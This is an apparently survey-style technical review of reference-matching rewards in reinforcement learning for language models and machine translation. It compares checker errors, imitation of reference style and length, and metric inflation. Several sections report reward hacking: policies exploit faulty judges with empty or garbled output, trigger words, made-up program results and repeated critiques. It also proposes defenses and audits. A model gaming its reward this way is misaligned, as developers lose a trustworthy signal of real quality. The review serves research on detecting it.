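A checker that rejects every answer in a group also leaves the policy with nothing to learn from that prompt. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of prompts, whereas language models that rechecked the answers found none for 35%. About 15% of prompts therefore gave no signal even though the policy had solved them at least once. This happens more often if rejections cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the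 same question, although question difficulty may explain part of this.

### What happened when researchers repaired the rejections

Huang et al. and Xu et al. address this problem in the same basic way. A rule-based checker judges each answer first, and a small language model rechecks the answers that the rules reject. The table compares policies trained with GRPO using the rules alone with policies trained using both checkers. Scores are comparable only within a row.

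| Training data and policy | Rules only | Rules, then a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues: DeepScaleR, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Huang and colleagues: Skywork-OR1, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| Huang and colleagues: general science, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Xu and colleagues: Big-Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Xu and colleagues: Big-Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2 | 60.0 |

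The gains are consistent but small compared with the error rates. Math-Verify had rejected about 6% of correct answers on DeepScaleR and 53% on the general science questions in the earlier test, but the repair raised scores by only 2.3 and 3.6 points respectively. The science score comes from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, so 3.6 points is seven questions. As with General-Reasoner's verifier, the policy probably learned to write answers in forms the rules accept.

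Xu and colleagues trained only on questions that had already produced false negatives, which should favor the repair. Nearly all of the average gain for Qwen2.5-7B came from one of the four tests, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Scores on the other three changed by about a point in either direction. But the researchers graded those three with Prime Verifier, which gives an advantage to the policy trained on its verdicts, so the benefit of the repair may be somewhat larger than the averages suggest.

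Using a language model to recheck answers that the rules reject creates a new risk, because the model also sees every wrong answer the rules reject and may accept some of them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognize more equivalent answers, which improved its results on a fixed test set. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy began to produce outputs that the model wrongly accepted, such as a single opening brace or long stretches of meaningless text. On the general science questions, the policy ended at 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training and well below the 41.4% it reached when trained with the rules alone.

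### Whether answers become more alike

If a reward favors one acceptable style by 20 to 1, the policy's answers should become less varied. Chang and colleagues found little sign of harm in creative writing, where this effect seems most likely to show. Training on BLEU gave clearly worse results than training with a reward model only for Qwen2.5-3B. Their Llama model scored 61.9 on creative tasks before training, 63.3 after training with a reward model, and 66.4 after training on BLEU.

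These scores measure quality but not variety. The benchmark used one answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. A model that wrote the same kind of story every time could still score well.

Jiang and colleagues measured variety directly by sampling five answers to each benchmark prompt and calculating Self-BLEU, the BLEU score of a model's answers against each other. A lower score means the answers share fewer phrases. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 24.0 after training with RLVRR and 23.9 after training with a reward model. Qwen's own conversational version of the model scored 23.7.

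This is good evidence that keyword matching doesn't make wording more uniform than a reward model does. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that RLVRR produces more diverse answers than other rewards do, but these numbers don't support that, because the reward model's result is marginally better. A reward model may itself narrow the range of answers, so similar results could mean that both methods reduce diversity. Self-BLEU measures overlap in phrasing, so it can't show whether five differently worded answers all recommend the same treatment.

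### Using several references

One remedy is to collect more references and give credit for matching any of them, but this can require many references if each is matched as a whole. For example, if an answer makes three independent points and each has three acceptable versions, there are 27 acceptable combinations, and three references match only three of them in full. RLVRR instead takes the best match for each key point separately, so three references that together contain every version can cover all 27.

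The drawback is that some combinations make no sense. This problem is worse for BLEU with several references, because it credits an n-gram that occurs in any reference. Suppose two physicians wrote "take drug A in the morning" and "take drug B at night", and the policy writes "take drug A at night", an answer that neither physician gave. With the smoothing described earlier, this scores 0.42 against the first reference and 0.45 against the second, but 0.60 against both together.

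Extra references made little difference in training with RLVRR. They didn't help BLEU either when Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts with different sets of references.

| References for the BLEU reward | Benchmark average |
| --- | --- |
| Original dataset | 45.3 |
| Original dataset plus four language models | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
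| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Five references did worse than the original references alone, but better than those from any single language model. A gap of 1.1 points between single runs may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to add more references.

The result for Gemini suggests how much a difference in detail can lower the reward. The policy trained with Gemini's references gained almost nothing over its starting score of 34.3. Those references averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so even a good answer would usually have been too short to avoid BLEU's length penalty.

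### Scoring content instead of text

Another approach replaces the reference text with a list of what an answer should contain. RLVRR does this in part by listing key points before taking keywords, but it still looks for particular words. When Jiang and colleagues skipped the key points and took keywords straight from the reference, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 31.1 to 30.2.

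Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General to Targeted Rewards*, removed the dependence on wording by scoring an answer according to what a reader could learn from it. Their method, ProxyReward, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes a broad question that needs a long answer, then about 15 true-or-false questions on points that the answer should cover.
2. The model being trained writes several long answers to the broad question.
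3. GPT-4o-mini reads each answer and responds to the true-or-false questions on that basis.
4. The score is the share of its responses that match the expected ones.

In the aspirin example, one question might be whether the answer says aspirin is unsafe for children with chickenpox. The answer that used "varicella" would get credit, but the opposite advice, which got full marks from keyword matching, would not.

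Guo and colleagues produced 9,271 broad questions in this way. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained on the pairs in two rounds of DPO, so the experiment did not test the method inside a GRPO loop. They evaluated the results on ProxyQA, a benchmark that scores long answers with the same kind of question, but written by people. The comparison runs used a general quality score from a language model judge.

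| Model | Before training | General judge | ProxyReward, two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.3 | 12.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 27.0 | 16.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.4 | 25.7 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.0 | 23.4 | 30.1 |

ProxyReward improved every model, but training used the same format as the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to mention as many checkable points as possible. The general judge was also a weak baseline, because it gave the 3-billion-parameter model's answers an average score of 99%, which left little room to separate good answers from bad.

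The choice of formula also matters. When Guo and colleagues scored precision instead of accuracy, all three Qwen models ended with lower scores than they started with. Precision usually means the share of "true" responses that are right. Nearly all the expected responses are "true", so precision in this sense is high for almost any answer and depends little on what the answer covers.

Scoring by questions should remove most penalties for wording, notation and order. It still penalizes a short answer that skips some of the listed points, and it gives no credit for a valid conclusion that the questions don't cover. False statements are not penalized unless they affect one of the responses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by a language model may carry its biases and errors, and this method has no expert's answer to check them against.

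### Adapting the reference to the answer

The remaining option is to change the reference. Shi and colleagues describe RevisEval, which generates a new reference adapted to each response it evaluates. If the response is brief or uses a different method, the new reference can match it, so the remaining differences are more likely to be real errors.

RevisEval is meant for evaluating finished answers, and using it as a reward would raise two problems. First, each answer in a GRPO group would have its own reference, so a higher score might mean that the reference was rewritten to be closer to the answer, not that the answer was better. Second, the rewriting model must distinguish a valid alternative from a mistake, the judgment the original reference was meant to make easier. If the model copies a wrong dose from the answer into the reference, the comparison will count that dose as correct.

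## Imitation of a reference's length, format and wording

Most methods of comparing an answer with a reference give some credit for matching its length, layout and tone as well as its content. A policy can therefore raise its reward by making its answers look more like the reference without making them more correct. In the best-documented cases, answers grew longer and covered more points while their accuracy stalled or fell. Some of the clearest measurements come from rewards that don't compare answers with a reference text, so they apply to reference matching only by analogy.

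### Why surface features are easy to learn

Suppose adding headings and a closing line of advice raises an answer's score by 0.05 on 90 out of 100 prompts, while giving the correct dose of bicarbonate raises it by 0.30 on one prompt. Over all 100 prompts, the headings and advice add 4.5 points and the correct dose adds 0.3. The starting model can already write headings, and 90 prompts reinforce the habit. But the policy has to work out the dose for that one question, and learning that dose helps little with other questions.

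GRPO makes this worse on hard prompts. If every sampled answer gives the wrong dose, the answers differ mainly in things like layout and length. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns the resulting small differences in reward into a full-sized update.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report figures that mostly fit this account. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to write long medical answers. As in one version of Gunjal and colleagues' method, a language model determined the reward by checking each answer against weighted criteria. The judge saw no reference answer, but the criteria come from a collection whose developers generated them from reference responses. The last column below shows the share of the initial shortfall that training removed.

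| What the criterion asks for | Met before training | Met after training | Shortfall removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% | 47% |
| Mention of a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% | 36% |
| A list of items | 28.0% | 46.1% | 25% |
| A specific statement | 21.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Clear style and communication | 54.2% | 59.9% | 12% |
| No errors | 36.2% | 39.1% | 5% |

Disclaimers improved most, and one disclaimer fits almost any medical question. Specific statements made up about half the total weight but improved much less. Style improved little, perhaps because many style criteria ask for plain, readable language, which is harder to keep up as answers get longer.

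### Style rewarded on purpose and by accident

Some developers want the policy to copy the reference's style. Half of the RLVRR reward comes from style checks based on the reference, and the RefMatch prompt has the judge look for similarity in style as well as meaning. Copying is then intended and does harm only when the reference's style doesn't suit the reader.

Other comparers reward style by accident. BLEU's length penalty and BERTScore recall make the score depend on the answer's length, and BLEU can give credit for headings just because the reference has them.

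Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments suggest that a reference can also limit formatting. The table shows the share of long benchmark answers that used Markdown, such as headings, bold type or code blocks.

| Model | Fine-tuned on the references | BLEU reward | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 71.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.8% | 70.9% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4% | 62.1% | 90.9% |

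The fine-tuned models give a rough idea of how often the references use Markdown. The BLEU-trained models used more formatting than the fine-tuned ones, but all three used less than their counterparts trained with the reward model. The BLEU-trained Qwen models wrote longer answers than the Qwen models trained with the reward model, while the BLEU-trained Llama model wrote shorter answers than its counterpart.

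A developer can estimate how much of a reward gain depends on wording by rephrasing the trained policy's answers and scoring them again. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that did this with a model that scores reasoning steps, and rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. That model used no reference, but the same test would work for a reward that does.

### When training amplifies a comparer's mistake

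Comparers also make mistakes unrelated to the reference's style, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain word. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied which of these mistakes a policy learns to exploit. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that was always right except for one deliberate mistake. The table shows the percentage of new sums that the trained models got right.

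| Mistake built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
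| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The checker's random mistakes mostly slowed learning, since a policy can't learn to cause them. When the checker rejected a particular layout, the policy learned to avoid it and then improved as usual.

Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. With "Certainly", the policy added the word to otherwise normal solutions, and once nearly every answer earned the full reward, it had little left to learn from. With "python", it wrote what looked like a program, followed by a made-up result.

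To find out what separates the two outcomes, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how often the starting model produced it. They also calculated its conditional advantage, the average GRPO advantage that outputs containing the phrase would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means these outputs are correct more often than other attempts at the same sums.

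| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Share of starting outputs | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Training amplifies a mistake in the reward if the policy already triggers it often enough and gains enough from it. Phrases that appear alongside correct answers spread even if they are fairly rare at first, and accuracy then levels off too low. A common phrase that appears alongside wrong answers can ruin the policy, while a rarer one tends to die out before it does harm.

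Two further tests support this. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" trained normally despite the faulty checker. When the checker accepted wrong "python" answers only half the time, the base models stopped exploiting it, probably because trying to answer correctly soon brought more reward.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm the policy. In one test, the researchers made the checker stricter, so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number. The stricter checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy ended up worse, especially with OLMo.

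All these answers are single numbers, so the results explain a mechanism but don't measure how common it is in long answers. Headings, extra length and polite phrases are common in a chat model's outputs and often appear in decent answers. By this logic, rewarding them should more often cause quality to level off than to collapse.

### Cases where the reward and the quality came apart

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with human-written references. They trained a model to write a critique of two answers and pick the better one. Part of the reward depended on how well the critique's points matched those in a human-written critique, with another language model doing the matching.

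Before training, they tested several ways to measure the match on 49 hand-labeled critiques. Recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, identified good critiques with 93.9% accuracy, the highest of any measure. But when they used recall as a reward, the model learned to write far too many critiques. Its reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

They switched to F1, which also counts precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. If the human made two points, a critique that makes ten, including those two, has perfect recall but a precision of 0.2, so its F1 is only 0.33.

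In longer runs, the model learned to exploit F1 too, by repeating the same critique. Suppose it makes two points and one of them matches, which gives an F1 of 0.5. If it makes the matching point nine times and the comparer counts every repetition, precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64. Wang and colleagues then had the comparer check for repetition first. They give no figures for either episode, but the measure that did best on fixed examples was the first to fail in training.

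The fine-tuned judge that Huang and colleagues used to recheck short mathematical answers against references failed in a similar way. Fine-tuning had raised its precision on a fixed test set from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward it gave kept rising while the score from GPT-4o, which served as the standard, fell. Gupta and Joshi report that the fall began near step 450. At its best, the policy trained with this judge averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the same small model without fine-tuning as judge. Language model judges sometimes accept empty or generic responses, and training can converge on these.

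Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best evidence on long answers, although their reward used criteria instead of a reference. GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly accurate judge, supplied the reward. Three stronger models then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the criteria.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
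| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. This follows from the reward, since 90.2% of its weight was on what an answer should contain and only 8.6% on what it should avoid. A reward based on recall against a reference has the same imbalance.

Factual correctness scores may have dropped because the answers made more claims, rather than because each claim became less reliable. The rating instructions base the score on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer can score lower just by making more claims. As answers to the same question met more of the content criteria, the share of claims that were false hardly changed, but the number of false claims rose, so a patient would still read more of them. The declines were smaller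 on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. No people rated the answers in either test.

### A habit that didn't come from the references

After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its benchmark answers with "Certainly!", and Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% with it. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so the models can't have learned it by matching them. After training with a reward model instead, they began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers, respectively, with "Sure!". Both openers were rare before training, and none of the Llama models used them much.

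Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency left over from Qwen's original training. The experiments with three-word phrases suggest a possible reason. The untrained Qwen models sometimes ignored the question, and an output that begins with "Certainly!" is probably an attempt to answer it. Such outputs would tend to have higher BLEU scores than the rest of their group, so GRPO would reinforce everything in them, including the opener. The opener itself would barely lower the score, since it adds only one word to a 300-word answer. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught Llama to reply to requests, so an opener would have made less difference there. This explanation is untested, but developers shouldn't assume that a new verbal habit came from the references.

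### Defenses

Counting precision as well as recall is the simplest fix, and good evidence supports it. This fix solved the first problem Wang and colleagues ran into, and RLVRR's penalty for extra keywords prevented a large drop in quality. Repetition needs a separate check, because a repeated correct point can count as precise.

Limiting length directly has worked less well. The small length penalty that Zhao and colleagues added to BERTScore had little effect. In arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. Most narrow ranges were hard for policies to exploit, but ranges that were wide or close to the policy's usual answer length were easier. A range based on the reference could easily be close to that usual length.

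Scoring content and style separately helps a developer see which one is rising, but adding the two scores still lets good style make up for bad content. Under RLVRR, an answer with none of the right keywords can earn half the maximum reward. Wang and colleagues avoided this by giving credit for a matching critique only when the model had also picked the better answer. Without that condition, the average over seven benchmarks was 62.8% instead of 63.4%, and similarity to the human critiques stalled or declined late in training. (The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, added a general style check to a verifier that compares an agent's actions with reference actions. The check stopped the agent from confusing the judge with needlessly complex text.

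A judge that plays no part in training can reveal problems that the reward misses, but it shouldn't use the same criteria as the reward. In the medical experiment, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the criteria. Without the criteria, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much independent information as two. People should also rate at least a sample of the answers, since human raters in the PrefBERT study disliked the wordy answers that GPT-4 had scored highly.

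Early stopping works if a measure other than the training reward determines when to stop. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a weaker judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450 while the training reward kept rising.

They propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the criteria in view, and a program measures how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the criteria are hidden. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. It can't reveal a flaw in the criteria, such as too little weight on accuracy.

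*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some of the criteria at random at each training step, so that a fixed template is rewarded less reliably. But this removes criteria about facts as often as those about disclaimers, so the template's relative value may not change much.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, and recommend auditing some answers for correctness. The arithmetic experiments give an idea of how many audits might be needed. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten repaired most of the damage from "Certainly"-type mistakes, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on one step in two. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers. Long answers have no perfect checker,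 so experts would have to do the auditing, and their time is the main expense that automatic comparers are meant to avoid.

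## What happened when translation systems were trained on reference metrics

Translation has the longest record of training neural networks against reference texts. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train translation systems since 2015, with millions of human-translated sentences as references. A typical output is one sentence of about 25 words, longer than most mathematics answers but much shorter than a physician's reply. The work up to 2023 is now mostly of historical interest because it used small models that could only translate, but several of the problems researchers found then have reappeared in language models trained in 2025 and 2026.

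### From predicting words to scoring sentences

Early neural translation systems learned to predict the reference token by token, as in SFT, but researchers compared the finished systems by BLEU. The training objective did not favor a nearly perfect translation over a useless one if neither was the reference. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, name this mismatch between training and evaluation and exposure bias as the two reasons for turning to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can use BLEU directly because it needs only each output's score, not the score's derivative.

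Ranzato and colleagues published an early method, MIXER, in 2015. A randomly initialized model almost never writes a translation that earns any reward, so MIXER first trained the model on ordinary token prediction. It then applied the reward to the last few words of each sentence and gradually included earlier words.

In the same year, Shen and colleagues proposed minimum risk training, which minimizes the expected loss

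R(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ\*₎ Σᵧ π(y|x) · Δ(y, y\*)

The first sum runs over training pairs of a source sentence x and a reference y\*, and the second over all possible translations y. Δ is the loss, for instance 1 − BLEU. Nobody can list every possible translation, so the model generates a small set of candidates, and the method rescales their probabilities to sum to one within the set:

q(y) = π(y|x)^α / Σ π(y′|x)^α

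Because of this rescaling, one candidate's weight can rise only if the combined weight of the others falls. Taking the derivative shows that the update favors candidates whose reward is above the set's weighted average, much as GRPO does.

### Google's system and its human raters

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a large system built for a public translation service. Google trained it on token prediction until it stopped improving, then added a reward called GLEU. GLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, and takes the lower of precision and recall. Suppose the output is the wrong advice "give aspirin to children with chickenpox" and the reference is the same sentence with "do not" in front. All 18 runs in the output are among the 26 in the reference, so precision is 1 and GLEU equals the recall, 18/26, or 0.69.

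Reinforcement learning raised BLEU for English to French from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters saw hardly any improvement. The paper offers three possible reasons: the raters compared few sentences, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not measure what people value in a translation.

Google could also get part of the BLEU gain without a reward, by using two optional corrections when the system searched for its best translation. One corrected for length and the other for source words left untranslated. Before reinforcement learning, the corrections raised BLEU on a development set from 30.3 to 31.4. Afterwards they raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2. During reinforcement learning, the model had already learned to do most of what the corrections did, so its lead over the earlier version shrank from 1.7 points without them to 0.8 with them.

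### Whether the reward did anything

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether such gains came from the reward. Training a German-to-English model with BLEU as the reward raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, and the score rose to 30.72.

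A constant reward can change the model because REINFORCE, the algorithm Choshen and colleagues used, reinforces whatever the model samples. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. On average, nine updates in ten raise the more likely word's raw score a little, and the tenth lowers it by nine times as much. These changes cancel out on average, but training rarely returns to the same half-finished sentence more than a few times, so the correction may never come. Words that were already likely become more likely, which can improve BLEU even though the model has learned nothing about translation. The researchers call this the peakiness effect. In their BLEU-trained model, the average entropy of the next-word distribution, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

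They also argued that reinforcement learning can rarely make an unlikely word likely. In a simulation with starting probabilities from a real translation model, the correct token received a reward of 2, the ten most likely tokens received 1, and all others received 0. Even with a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one, the correct token became the most likely within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth, its probability barely moved in a million updates. In the real model, about half of the correct tokens that weren't already in first place ranked fourth or lower.

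Minimum risk training did no better in these simulations, and Choshen and colleagues prove that it doesn't maximize the expected reward. In their counterexample, the best value of the model's single parameter is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied with experiments in two settings. In the first, the German-to-English model had already trained on the data that reinforcement learning then used. In the second, it had trained on data from a different domain and had to adapt. The table shows BLEU scores, with those for the trained models averaged over three runs.

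| Further training | Familiar data | New domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five candidates | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | not run | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the constant reward made the model worse at the usual learning rate and gained only 0.09 points at a lower one. Yet the constant reward sharpened the model's output distribution more than any other method, so sharpening can't explain the gains from the BLEU reward. Subtracting the running average reward helped because updates could then make bad translations less likely as well as good ones more likely. More exploratory sampling also moved more of the correct words out of the lowest ranks.

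The reply shows that the reward matters when the model still has something to learn. On familiar data, no method gained more than 0.6 BLEU points, so a small side effect of training could easily be mistaken for learning. Both teams measured success in BLEU, which was also the reward, and neither asked people to rate the translations. In the new domain, fine-tuning on the references still beat every form of reinforcement learning, as it often did when Chang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of updates.

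GRPO wouldn't reproduce the constant-reward result, because equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero. The equivalent control is a random reward, which both Chang et al. and Jiang et al. ran.

### Metrics that learn from human ratings

Researchers next tried rewards that match human judgments more closely than BLEU does. Most of these are neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations, but they differ in which texts they take as input.

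| Metric | Uses the source | Uses a reference | Trained on human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, BERTScore | No | Yes | No |
| BLEURT | No | Yes | Yes |
| COMET | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COMETKiwi | Yes | No | Yes |
| XCOMET, MetricX-24 | Yes | Optional | Yes |

A score computed without a reference is a quality estimate. It works like an ordinary reward model, so training on it isn't reference matching, although developers often combine the two methods.

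Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained models on BLEURT to translate four languages into English. For each sentence, they generated ten candidates and widened the gap in probability between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. BLEURT rose by 11% to 80%, while BLEU fell for three of the four languages. The largest drop was for Japanese, from 28.81 to 20.75.

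Crowd workers then compared translations from German, Russian and Japanese, with 50 comparisons per language for each pair of models. The table shows the combined majority verdicts on adequacy, which is how well a translation conveys the intended meaning.

| Comparison | First model better | Tie | Second model better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEURT-trained against untrained | 24% | 54% | 22% |
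| BLEU-trained against untrained | 26% | 57% | 16% |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27% | 49% | 23% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT improves adequacy, but the BLEURT-trained model beat the untrained model by about three sentences, and the BLEU-trained model beat it by more. The evidence is better for coverage (how much of the content survives), where the BLEURT-trained model won 23% of comparisons and lost 17%. The workers judged mainly against the reference, since few could read the source, but their verdicts on Japanese are still informative. The BLEURT-trained model won 26% of those comparisons on adequacy and lost 29%, so a drop of eight BLEU points had little visible effect on meaning.

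### A hotel review that translates everything

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found a far worse outcome. They applied minimum risk training with six metrics to translation between English and German, Chinese and Finnish. When they trained an English-to-German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% but its BLEU score fell to zero. The model translated a large share of the 3,003 test sentences into nearly the same garbled German praise for a hotel's location and staff. One version appeared 689 times and a nearly identical one 386 times.

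BLEURT scored this text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a sentence about sunshine. A translation system trained on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability that another language model assigns to it, output the word "Mallorca!" over and over.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews. The model could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT happened to score them highly. Training a different starting model might never have exposed this flaw in BLEURT.

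The findings of the two BLEURT studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Shu and colleagues translated only into English, and in that direction Yan and colleagues also found that training on BLEURT was stable and improved scores on other learned metrics. Yan and colleagues had problems when they translated out of English. Their English-to-German run also took 5,750 updates to reach its highest BLEURT score, compared with 100 for German to English, which left much more time for training to find a flaw in the metric.

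BLEU can fall while BLEURT rises either because the model chooses good wording that differs from the reference or because it writes text that exploits BLEURT instead of translating the source. In one of Shu and colleagues' examples, the reference mentions "recent" scientific achievements, the untrained model wrote "modern" and the BLEURT-trained model wrote "latest". "Latest" is closer in meaning, but BLEU gives neither word any credit. Enough choices like this can lower BLEU while the translations stay the same or improve. Other metrics help to tell the two cases apart. When Yan and colleagues trained the English-to-German model on COMET, BLEU fell by 15%, but BLEURT and another learned metric, UniTE, rose. When they trained it on BLEURT, all the other metrics collapsed.

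Two repairs that tied the model to individual words again both worked. One gave ordinary token prediction 40% to 60% of the weight in the training objective. The other combined BLEURT with BERTScore in the reward, after which the model no longer gave different sentences the same translation. Combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, perhaps because the same text rarely exploits both metrics.

### Language models trained on the same metrics

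In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied these rewards to general language models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 13,130 Chinese and English sentence pairs, using BLEU, COMETKiwi or their sum as the reward. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores for English-to-Chinese translation.

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
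| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

In English-to-Chinese translation, training on COMETKiwi alone lowered BLEU by eight points, because COMETKiwi doesn't use the reference and so nothing kept the policy close to the reference's wording. Training on BLEU alone barely changed the other two metrics, and in Chinese-to-English translation it lowered both. Training on the sum of the rewards reduced COMETKiwi's gain but produced the highest BLEU score.

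Reinforcement learning also scored higher on XCOMET than fine-tuning on the same sentence pairs (about 76 compared with 74.29). Writing out reasoning first made almost no difference (76.36 with it, 76.03 without). The advantage over fine-tuning fits the pattern in long answers, because COMETKiwi adds information from human ratings that the references don't contain.

The model trained on both rewards averaged 62.25 across the three metrics, slightly above GPT-4o's 61.86. This doesn't establish that it translates as well as GPT-4o, because two of the three metrics were also its training rewards and no human compared the translations.

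### Grading a system with its own reward

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers evaluate a system with a metric that also shaped its output. They had a model write 20 translations of each sentence and used a metric to pick one. They didn't test reinforcement learning, but picking translations this way shows the same distortion without any training. The table shows scores for English to Chinese.

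| Metric that picked the translation | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (one translation only) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Each metric scored translations more favorably when it had been used to pick them. The same happened with a language model judge on Chinese-to-English translation. Using the judge to pick translations raised the average rating it gave from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

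The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric, but this fails if the two metrics share biases. COMET and BLEURT disagree in the table, but in the other three language pairs, choosing translations with either metric raised both scores. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores for individual sentences, though less than choosing them with COMET did. They saw the same kind of inflation when they compared COMET with human ratings.

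This affects how to read the *MT-R1-Zero* results, since XCOMET is in the same metric family as COMETKiwi. It also complicates an earlier result. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) used a COMET quality estimate as the reward and BLEURT as an independent check. BLEURT rose only from 75.90 to 75.94, so reinforcement learning alone brought almost no benefit even on a somewhat favorable check.

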